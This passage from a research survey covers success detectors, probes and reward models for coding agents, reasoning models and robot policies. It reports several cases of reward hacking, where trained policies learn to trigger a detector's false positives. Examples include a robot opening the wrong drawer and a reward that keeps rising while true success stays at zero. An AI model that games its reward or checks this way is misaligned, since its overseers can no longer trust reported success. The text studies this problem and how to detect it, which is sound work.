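The researchers also built predictors from visible behaviour, such as message length, repeated actions and error words. For some agents, these predictors began to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task as the run progressed. Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor directly on same-task pairs helped only a little, with an AUROC of 0.547 after five turns. On Silva and colleagues' runs, behaviour was uninformative early on, but AUROC reached 0.656 when the predictor used the whole run.

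Some agents never showed the pattern. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through twenty turns. The SWE-agent runs came from three Llama 3 models, and the larger model was again harder to predict. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

A comparison of 17 models gives a similar result. The weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, the two strongest had 0.490 and 0.444, and the correlation between capability and AUROC was −0.66. The figures for single models are noisy because the comparison uses only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 60 per model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this relationship only as an association, since the models differ in more than capability. One plausible explanation is that weak agents often fail visibly, by getting stuck or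 repeating errors, while a strong agent's failed run looks like competent work until the tests run. If so, behavioural monitors will become less useful as agents improve. It is unknown whether the same is true of probes, because the probes in this study stopped at turn ten.

Measuring when a signal appears requires a careful definition of "partway". Some evaluations test a predictor when a run is 25 percent complete. That point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown during a live run, so testing there gives the predictor information about the length. When researchers rebuilt Automata, a published monitor, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25 percent mark but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen a similar amount of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

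### How accurate early stopping has to be

The most obvious use for an early warning of failure is to stop the run and use the remaining tokens on something else. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each point, a policy picks a task, draws one of its recorded runs at random and subtracts that run's tokens from the budget. The goal is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

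Knowing which tasks are easy greatly increased the number solved on a fixed token budget. With 2 million tokens and Qwen's runs, cycling through the tasks in order solved 53 of them. A policy that favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they needed, starting from Laguna's success rates on the same tasks, solved 162. With perfect knowledge of Qwen's own success rates, it would have solved 173. The difficulty signal that inflates pooled AUROC is therefore useful for choosing tasks.

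On 250 of Laguna's tasks, the researchers let Automata stop runs after five turns. When they added stopping to the task-choosing policy, it solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, which is consistent with no effect. Stopping runs without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks did.

They then simulated monitors of different accuracies to find how accurate one must be for early stopping to help. The threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

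A simplified calculation suggests why the bar is so high. Suppose all runs of a task cost the same, the monitor checks each run after a fraction $f$ of its tokens, and it stops a share $q$ of all runs. It then saves $(1-f)q$ of the tokens. If it also stops a share $\alpha$ of the runs that would have succeeded, the number of successes per token rises only when

$$\alpha < (1-f)\,q.$$

Stopping runs early is worthwhile only if the share of successes lost is smaller than the share of tokens saved. For example, a monitor might check each run after a fifth of its tokens and stop half of the runs that would fail and a fifth of those that would succeed. On a task with a 50 percent success rate, it stops 35 percent of runs, saves 28 percent of the tokens and loses 20 percent of the successes, so it is worthwhile. On a task with a 90 percent success rate, it stops 23 percent of runs and saves only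 18 percent of the tokens, but still loses 20 percent of the successes, so it does more harm than good.

A policy that chooses tasks well starts with the ones the agent nearly always solves, so a monitor has few failures to catch among them. A larger budget lets the policy reach harder tasks, which would explain why the required accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.84 as the budget doubled. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million.

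These thresholds depend on the benchmark and the budget, and they come from replays rather than live agents. They are also based only on solved tasks per token. An overseer who wants to stop an agent before it damages something might accept many more false alarms and would need a different calculation, but would still need a within-task signal.

### The same confusion in a single chain of reasoning

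In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found the same thing in models that reason at length before answering. David (2025) had reported that a probe could predict from the first four tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. But David's data had only one attempt per problem. It therefore contained no same-problem pairs, so $w$ is zero and the AUROC can't directly show whether the probe can tell attempts at the same problem apart.

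Bulut repeated the test on a public dataset in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, attempted each of 128 competition maths problems 256 times. After four tokens the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's figure. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. It stayed at about 0.50 at all ten positions Bulut tested, up to token 512.

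The pooled score also fell quickly, to 0.59 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state carries a lot of information about the prompt at the start of the reasoning, including how hard the problem is, and that this information fades as the model writes. Information about the attempt itself probably wouldn't fade in the same way, since the model has written more of the attempt by then.

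A probe trained on mixed problems might miss an attempt-level signal, as in the coding study. Bulut checked for this after the main analysis by subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training, which removes most of what the probe could use to recognise the problem. The resulting probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 at token 32 and then mostly stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. So there is some signal about the attempt, but it is very small on average.

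The probes' accuracy varied by problem, however. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three stood out, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. The model rarely failed on these three, which accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of them, wrong answers were a sixth to a quarter as long as right ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. Apparently, a probe can detect an unusual kind of failure almost immediately, but can't yet distinguish ordinary failures on hard problems from successes.

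Bulut also tested how well a very crude estimate of a problem's difficulty predicts whether an answer is correct. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.873. For 92 percent of the problems, there was only one other attempt. Bulut reports that published results for probes on reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95, so a single extra attempt does about as well as many of them.

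A separate experiment, with a test plan fixed in advance, tested whether early signals improve on a baseline that uses the problem's text statistics, topic and official difficulty level. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. This is weak evidence either way, because the test used only 33 runs and the confidence interval for the change ran from -0.05 to +0.17.

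### Success also depends on the remaining budget

Bulut raises another difficulty with asking whether "this attempt" will succeed. Xu and colleagues measured value by the success rate of repeated continuations, but a jump in that rate at some point in the reasoning may not mean that the model had a breakthrough there.

Bulut looked for such jumps by having two small models continue their own reasoning from different points, with a limit of 1,024 tokens to finish. One of them, Ministral-3, seemed to have clear breakthroughs midway. But when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model could solve the same problems when continuing from just the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The jump had marked the point where the remaining work fit within 1,024 tokens. Bulut then compared partial attempts with fresh starts given the same total number of tokens. In only one of 178 combinations of problem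 and model did the partial attempt have a large advantage on a problem that a fresh start with 4,096 tokens didn't usually solve.

Continuing a long partial attempt that was already going well beat starting again in all nine cases where an exact comparison was possible, by a median of 31 percentage points. Giving the fresh start a larger budget usually closed the gap. This is another reason for caution about early stopping, since a false alarm throws away work that the agent has to redo.

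The same issue affects Rogers and colleagues' estimates of when a robot's failure becomes irreversible. Their simulated continuations had to finish within the original limit of 520 steps. Only 0.2 percent succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18 to 23 percent with 200 left, so some may have failed only because they ran out of steps. They therefore excluded points of no return after step 420.

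### Which results for answers and robots have faced this test

Few of the results in earlier sections include a within-task comparison. Probes that read a language model's state before it starts to answer can't pass one. Kirin's probe and Xu and colleagues' dopamine probe, which read the state later in an answer, do better, though Kirin's was largely detecting early conclusions, which resemble the short wrong answers that Bulut found. Zhang and colleagues (2025) probed the state just after a model had written an intermediate answer. Bulut predicts that a within-task comparison would substantially reduce the accuracy reported for probes of this kind, but hasn't tried it.

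Studies of agents omit within-task figures just as often. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round of a text-based crafting game, but gives no within-task figure, even though the study had eight attempts at each task.

For robots, the best check so far is *SAFE*'s real-arm experiment, where balanced numbers of successes and failures ruled out task difficulty as an explanation for the detector's performance. However, the detector did much worse on new tasks. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.972 for detecting that a failure is close, but the probe's training and test data shared the same task, starting position and random seed, so it is hard to say how well the probe would work under other conditions.

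Rogers and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much task difficulty could contribute to a predictor's score. OpenVLA's success rate on their ten tasks ranged from 12 percent, for putting two moka pots on a stove, to 80 percent, for putting a book in a caddy. The listed rates imply that a predictor using only each task's success rate would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. Their predictors scored 0.80 and 0.81 over all moments of the test runs. For moments before the point of no return, the better of the two scored 0.71. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, but before that point their predictor may have done no better than a list of success rates.

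The better predictor used features from a sparse autoencoder, and task difficulty shows up in those too. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 runs where it was most active and counted the successes. Four features tied for the strongest association with failure, with one success in 30. For three of them, all 30 runs came from the moka-pot task, where about four successes in 30 would be normal, so a feature that only responded to moka pots would look much the same. The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its 30 runs came from four different tasks. From the recordings, the researchers found that it was most active when the robot had almost stopped moving next to the object it was supposed to pick up.

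## Can these signals serve as rewards and verifiers?

Success detectors are already used to train robots and language models, and in tests on real robots some of the resulting policies performed much better. How accurate a detector has to be depends on how it is used. It can select which recorded attempts a policy learns from or determine when an episode is over. It can also serve as a reward model, whose score trains a policy, or as a verifier, which accepts, rejects or ranks candidate actions or answers.

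### What a false positive costs

A false positive is a failed attempt that the detector calls a success.

| Job | Effect of a false positive | Effect of a missed success |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering recorded attempts | The policy imitates a failure | The policy loses one good example |
| Rewarding a policy | The policy learns to repeat the failure | The policy learns more slowly |
| Ranking candidates | A wrong candidate may come first | A right candidate may lose its place |
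| Ending an episode | The robot stops with the task undone | The robot carries on and may undo its work |

False positives make up a larger share of what a filter keeps when the policy is weak. Suppose a detector accepts 80 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures. If the policy succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the filter keeps 48 successes and 4 failures. If it succeeds in only 10, the filter keeps 8 successes and 9 failures.

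*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, distinguishes between using a detector to filter or rank recorded attempts and using it to reward a policy. Recorded attempts don't depend on the detector's score, so a rare error affects only a few of them. Training, however, pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest, so the policy can learn to trigger a rare error routinely.

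Ranking moves towards the second case as the number of candidates grows. If 1 percent of wrong answers score higher than any right answer, the chance that a set of wrong candidates contains at least one such answer is about 4 percent for a set of 4 and 92 percent for a set of 256.

### Rewarding what a video predictor expects

An early way to get a reward from a model that only watches was to ask how predictable the agent's behaviour looked. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video predictor on recordings of experts and then left it unchanged. Their method, VIPER, gives an agent the reward

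$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{explore}},$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the video so far and $x_{t+1}$ is the next frame. The first term is high when the agent does what an expert would probably have done next. The second is a bonus for exploring, with weight $\beta$.

VIPER was tested on 28 simulated tasks, with success measured by each task's true reward, which the agents never received. On 15 movement tasks and seven Atari games, they performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On six robot-arm tasks they did better, probably because the true reward there arrives only after a long sequence of correct actions. But for the movement tasks and the games, the expert videos came from agents that had learned from the true reward, so the choice of videos gave VIPER information about success.

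Likely behaviour can fail, even when every video in the training set shows a success. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If it is flipped 1,000 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 400 tails. An agent that only maximises likelihood aims for the equivalent of all heads, and the agents' behaviour collapsed without the exploration bonus.

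For the robot arm, the most predictable behaviour was to stay still, because neighbouring frames of the demonstrations barely differed. The predictor rated motionless videos highly, and the policies rarely moved until the researchers used only every fourth frame. In the Pong demonstrations, the experts' opponent never scored, so once an agent lost a point, the predictor rated the displayed score as unlikely and the agent played more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the predictor made play more stable.

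### Teaching a reward model what failure looks like

Later reward models learn about success from labels, but most robot recordings show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successful videos into failures in two ways. They changed a video's instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. Other models proposed and checked these labels, and the researchers added real failures from robot evaluations that people had scored.

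RoboReward gives a whole run a score from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. The researchers chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks, where policies learned much faster from a model that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure. They then fine-tuned vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 examples. On a human-checked test set, the larger model's scores were off by 0.665 points on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini. Training without the artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450.

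Lee and colleagues used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two unfamiliar tasks, without fine-tuning the reward model further. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a commercial model specially trained on robot data.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
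| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's scores were clearly good enough to learn from. They fell short of human rewards by five trials on the first task and two on the second, which is too few to be sure of the gap's size. The gap may also partly reflect the type of reward rather than accuracy, because the person gave a reward of 0 or 1 and the models gave a score from 1 to 5.

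Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), the detector from the drawer example in section one, is built on a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a special token inserted after each frame of a video. Two small networks use the hidden states at these tokens to estimate the robot's progress and the probability that it has succeeded. A third network uses another token, placed after a pair of videos, to predict in which video the robot carries out the instruction better.

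In a demonstration, the progress target rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the success target is 1 only at the last frame. Failed runs have no obvious progress curve, so the model learns from them by comparing them with successful runs of the same task. It also compares videos that match the instruction with videos that don't, and normal videos with partly reversed ones. The training set has over a million runs from 21 types of robot.

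Liang and colleagues used recordings from new places to test which parts of this training helped. They measured the correlation between score and time in successful runs, and Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores order failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task. A τ of 1 means a perfect order.

| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
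| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to tell good runs from bad ones doubled, while the correlation with time barely changed. This strongly supports section two's warning that a score can rise steadily over time and still be a poor indicator of success.

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer both to supply the reward and to end the episodes, so a person only had to reset the scene. A real robot's success rate rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes of training. With the smaller RoboReward model instead, the rate reached 55 percent. On a two-stage task, where the detector also triggered the switch to the second stage, the success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer but stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

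They attribute the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the episode before the robot could correct it. Robometer has a milder form of the same weakness, as its scores for the wrong drawer showed.

Robometer also worked as a filter for training data. The researchers used it to pick 100 clips per task from unlabelled recordings and fine-tuned a policy on them. Averaged over two tasks, this policy succeeded 4.5 times as often as one trained on clips from the best alternative filter. Some of the other filters found plenty of clips of the right task, but more of those clips showed failures or clumsy attempts than Robometer's.

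The evidence that Robometer works as an alarm is much weaker. On 100 real runs, its average F1 for detecting failure was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward. But 70 of those runs were failures, so raising an alarm on every run would score about 0.82 if the failures were spread evenly over the tasks.

### Setting a threshold on "yes"

If a detector outputs a probability, its user can choose to have fewer false positives but miss more successes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this in *VLAW* to filter a robot policy's attempts inside a world model. They ran the policy, π0.5, on a real robot 50 times for each of five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and scooping peanuts, and fine-tuned the world model on the recordings. The policy then made 500 attempts per task in generated video in each of two rounds. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on the real outcomes, judged each attempt,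 and the policy was trained to imitate the accepted attempts.

When the judge simply answered yes or no, it was too generous. The researchers therefore read the probability it gave to the word "yes", much as TOPReward does with "True", and accepted an attempt only if that probability was above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that a person had labelled:

| Rule and actual outcome | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
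|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, real success | 15 | 7 |
| Direct answer, real failure | 8 | 10 |
| "Yes" above 0.8, real success | 10 | 12 |
| "Yes" above 0.8, real failure | 2 | 16 |

The threshold raised overall accuracy only from 25 to 26 correct verdicts out of 40, but it changed which mistakes the judge made. The share of failures among accepted attempts fell from 35 to 17 percent, while the share of successes that the judge recognised fell from 68 to 45 percent. This trade-off is worthwhile when the attempts are generated video, because the researchers can generate more to replace the discarded successes. On a real robot, each attempt takes an operator's time, so the same threshold could discard too many successes.

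The generated video can also show successes that wouldn't really have happened, as Liu and colleagues found with their world model. Guo and colleagues took 20 clips where the real robot had failed and replayed the recorded actions in the world model. The model showed 11 of them as successes after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations alone, and one after fine-tuning on the policy's own attempts as well.

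On the real robot, average success rose from 46.0 percent to 86.8 percent after two rounds. Imitating only the successful real attempts, without generated video, reached 75.2 percent, which is evidence that the filtered video helped. The researchers didn't train a policy on the attempts that passed the direct yes-or-no test, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the threshold.

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, used verdicts on generated video as a reward. Their policy made eight attempts at a task inside a world model, and GPT-4o gave each one a reward $r_k$ of 1 or 0. The training signal for attempt $k$ was its advantage,

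$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

With this method, accepting a failed attempt can do more harm than missing a successful one. If all eight attempts fail and GPT-4o wrongly accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35, so the group mainly trains the policy to repeat the failed attempt. If one attempt succeeds and GPT-4o misses it, all eight rewards are 0 and the method discards the group, which wastes computation but doesn't train the policy on a false reward.

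GPT-4o's verdicts were nonetheless useful. The table gives success rates on a real robot, in percent, over 50 trials per task.

| Training | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant into sink | Eggplant into basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 40 | 62 | 4 | 8 |
| Imitating accepted attempts | 30 | 60 | 10 | 17 |
| Reward from GPT-4o in the world model | 58 | 62 | 72 | 78 |
| Reward from a conventional simulator | 34 | 74 | 32 | 40 |

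Sharma and colleagues gave imitation and reinforcement learning the same number of steps in the world model, but imitation used only the accepted attempts from one fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also used the rejected attempts and kept updating the policy that produced them. GPT-4o did not judge the real-robot trials, but another learned model did. According to Wan and colleagues, AutoEval, the public testing station that ran the trials, decides success with a trained classifier.

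### Rewards from inside a language model

The robot rewards above come from a separate observer. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead took a reward from a language model's own hidden states. Their work, from Goodfire, a company that studies neural network internals, aims to make the model Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods in long answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the model's claims with web searches, and the researchers trained probes to reproduce its verdicts. One probe locates each factual claim, and another estimates whether it is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model is shown the claim again and keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolved the error. The reward is this estimate multiplied by two scores from the original model, one for readability and one for staying on topic. During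 training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the model being trained can affect its reward only through what it writes.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent. That figure combines three effects:

- The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place, which contributed 10 points.
- Retractions and corrections fixed some of the claims it did make, for another 13.
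- The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

The system also wrote 32 versions of each correction and used the probes to choose among them. Without inserted corrections, the reduction was 31 percent. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the monitor and inserted corrections. A large part of the 58 percent reduction therefore comes from using the detector while the model answers, and only some from using it as a reward.

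The main check isn't fully independent, because Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. Falsehoods that Gemini tends to miss would go undetected in both the labels and the grades. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand and looked for ways the model might have cheated. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before training, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. With inserted corrections, it made 59, so making fewer claims may explain a small part of the improvement.

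The probes were also good at ranking. When picking from 256 candidate corrections, they were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma was when it rated the candidates from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model represents an ordering that it can't put into words. But only the probes had learned from Gemini's labels. The comparison also left out Gemma's output probabilities, and TOPReward showed that asking a model for a written number is a poor way to get its judgment.

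Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had checked everything.

*LaSeR* (2025) trains a language model to produce its own verdict as it finishes an answer. The method picks a token $z$ in advance and reads the probability $\pi$ that the model would write it next. The score is

$$s = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(z \mid \text{question, answer}) - c\big),$$

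where $c$ is a constant calculated beforehand and $\beta$ is a scaling factor from the training objective. An external verifier checks the answer, and an extra loss term, the squared difference between $s$ and the verifier's reward, pulls the two together. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = -23$, a score of 1 for a right answer requires a log-probability of −13, or about two in a million. The model can therefore carry the score without ever writing the token.

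The score can then contribute to the reward, and *LaSeR* reports that it is accurate enough at test time to improve the choice between solutions. Because training fits the score to an outside check, its accuracy is evidence that a model can learn to express such a verdict, but not that the verdict existed before training.

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback uses the model's own confidence as the reward, with no outside check. Confidence can be measured, for instance, by how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. This differs from *LaSeR* and from probes trained on checked answers, which reward correctness or an estimate of it. Rewarding confidence helps only where the model already tends to be right.

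Here are two invented questions with two possible answers each. The model gets the first right 60 percent of the time and the second 30 percent of the time. Rewarding confidence pushes it towards whichever answer it already prefers, so if training runs its full course, it always gets the first right and always gets the second wrong:

| | Before | After rewarding confidence | After rewarding correctness |
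|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on question 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on question 2 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| Average probability of the preferred answer | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Average accuracy improves, so a benchmark would show a real gain, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are right. The confidence score reaches its maximum in both cases, so only a comparison with known answers can reveal the loss on the second question. Xu and colleagues' search experiment also suggests that learning from outcomes helps, because the dopamine probe, which was trained on them, chose better continuations than the model's own estimate of correctness did.

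### Do cheaper verdicts say less about the task?

Wan and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern. They compare verifiers by availability, which is higher when verdicts come easily, early and often, and by credibility, which is how informative a high score is about the task. They sort verifiers into human judges, written rules, trained or pretrained models, and signals from the robot's own policy or world model. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across these families. They put VIPER and SAFE in the last family, whose scores reflect what is familiar or predictable to a model, so a failure that looks familiar can score high.

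Many of the results above suggest that signals that are easier to get are less reliable. People gave better rewards than RoboReward. VIPER's reward is available at every frame and needs no labels, but it was highest for a robot that stood still. Early verdicts were also weak, as probes on coding agents could hardly tell in the first ten turns which attempts at a task would succeed.

The pattern doesn't hold within a family, though. Robometer scores every frame and RoboReward scores each run once, yet policies trained with Robometer did better. RoboReward also beat a commercial model that probably cost far more to develop, judging by its maker's resources. What the models had learned about failure seems to have mattered more than how often they gave a score. Goodfire's probes look like another exception, at about a ninetieth of the price of Gemini's checks, but their credibility comes from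 Gemini's labels, so the expensive judgment came before training instead of during it.

The survey acknowledges that written rules in simulators are a partial exception. A simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so a rule can check success easily and as often as needed. But an accurate verdict is of limited use if the simulator differs from the world the robot will work in. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the conventional simulator produced worse real-world policies than GPT-4o's verdicts on three of four tasks.

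The claim is best read as a summary of the field and not as a measured law, because Wan and colleagues don't score the verifiers on a common scale of credibility. They also point out that nearly all published accuracy figures come from attempts that nobody had optimised against the verifier. For a verifier that serves as a reward, they propose scoring the first and last versions of the policy twice, once with that verifier and once with a panel of others that played no part in training. The useful number is

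$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}},$$

the panel's estimate of the improvement divided by the training verifier's. If the training verifier's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and the panel's rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio is 0.3, and the panel confirms less than a third of the apparent gain. The panel has to make different mistakes from the training verifier for this to work, since judges that all overlook the wrong drawer would confirm the whole gain.

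## What does a policy learn when it is trained on a flawed success detector?

In the simplest case, the policy learns to trigger the detector's false positives and never learns the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The only reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged from video after every step whether the task was complete. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero.

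On clips cut from three expert demonstrations, the detector wrongly reported success in only 5.3 percent of those where the task was unfinished, but it correctly reported success in just 0.6 percent of those where the nut was in place. It was therefore about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one on these clips, so its rewards did little to train the policy to finish.

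Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by having a second model rewrite the detector's instruction until it made fewer mistakes on the demonstrations, counting false positives far more heavily than missed successes. For the nut task, false positives fell to zero and the share of successes the detector recognised rose to 14.9 percent. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points after 100 episodes. However, the false positives were counted on the same expert demonstrations that guided the rewriting, so the detector may still give false positives on a policy's own mistakes. The rewriting can also change the task. One new instruction for closing a box requires the box to be lifted off the table, which the original didn't mention.

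This kind of failure is common when general-purpose models supply the reward. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks and compared the progress each reward model reported with the true progress. With GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro as the reward model, policies mostly failed by earning high scores without doing the task. Sometimes the reward model mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. Policies reached at least 50 percent success on seven tasks with GPT-5 and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a model trained for this purpose. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, its scores were usually low, so it gave them too little guidance but didn't reward the failure. High-scoring failures became more common when SOLE-R1's training data didn't include realistic failed attempts.

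### Success and wrong-drawer failures can rise together

Luo and colleagues found that the policy in the drawer task from section one got better at the task and also became more likely to open the wrong drawer. This problem is harder to spot than a policy that never succeeds.

The experiment started with a policy trained on demonstrations, which opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts. In another 14.1 percent, it failed to open the middle drawer but pulled the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 mm further. The policy was then trained for 5,040 simulated attempts, with Robometer's estimate of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. In a control, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened, up to the required 54 mm. The table gives changes in percentage points over 512 test attempts per trained policy.

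| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures increased in all five runs with Robometer and all three with RoboReward. The small increase under the simulator's reward is well within the 3.6-point margin of error. Since the starting policy and training method were the same, the difference must come from the reward.

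The published recipe rewards progress, penalizes every step, and ends an episode once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89 percent of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73 percent of successes. The failures also passed it earlier on average, which means fewer step penalties, so opening the wrong drawer could bring more reward than opening the right one.

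Most of the new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had already been failing in other ways. On a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Over five runs, of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy had learned to open drawers, but not to pick the one named in the instruction.

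The problem carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each source of reward. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8 percent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 17.5 percent and opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent. Those trained with the simulator's measurement succeeded in 20.0 percent and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0 percent. The wrong-drawer rate was therefore 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measurement, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25.

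### Why the usual checks pass

People who use a reward model usually check that it separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks here. Its overall AUROC is 0.850, but, as section one showed, it was only 0.539 between successes and wrong-drawer failures. The success rate rose from 17 to 27 percent, but that looks less like good progress when wrong-drawer openings are also counted.

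Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models can score attempts too highly because robot datasets contain too few failures. They tested three other reward models on pairs of real robot attempts that people had scored. The models' scores matched people's judgments of which attempt was better in 72 to 77 percent of pick-and-place pairs, but only 52 to 62 percent of tool-use pairs. In one example, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was instructed to avoid, but the scores keep rising.

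But more failure data may not be enough, since Liang and colleagues had already trained Robometer on failed attempts and on videos paired with instructions for other tasks. A model can learn to reject these mismatched instructions without learning to tell two drawers apart, and Robometer's scores fit this explanation. Its average score for successful drawer attempts fell from 0.68 to 0.01 when Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", but rose to 0.75 when they named the top drawer instead. They recommend training on videos of the same action applied to a different object in the same scene.

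### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple model of training explains why wrong-drawer failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy is then

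$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is a whole attempt and $r(\tau)$ is its reward. Each attempt the starting policy might make becomes more or less likely according to its reward. A large $\beta$ means weak optimisation, because the policy stays close to where it started.

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. Averaging this over the attempts with outcome $c$, and dividing by the average over all attempts, gives

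$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $p_0(c)$ is how often the outcome occurs at the start, $\bar r_c$ is its mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean reward over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, the overall mean score was only 0.32 because the many attempts that made no progress scored low. The table uses the formula with $1/\beta = 2$, which was chosen to bring the predicted gain in success close to the measured gain. Rates are in percent and changes are in percentage points.

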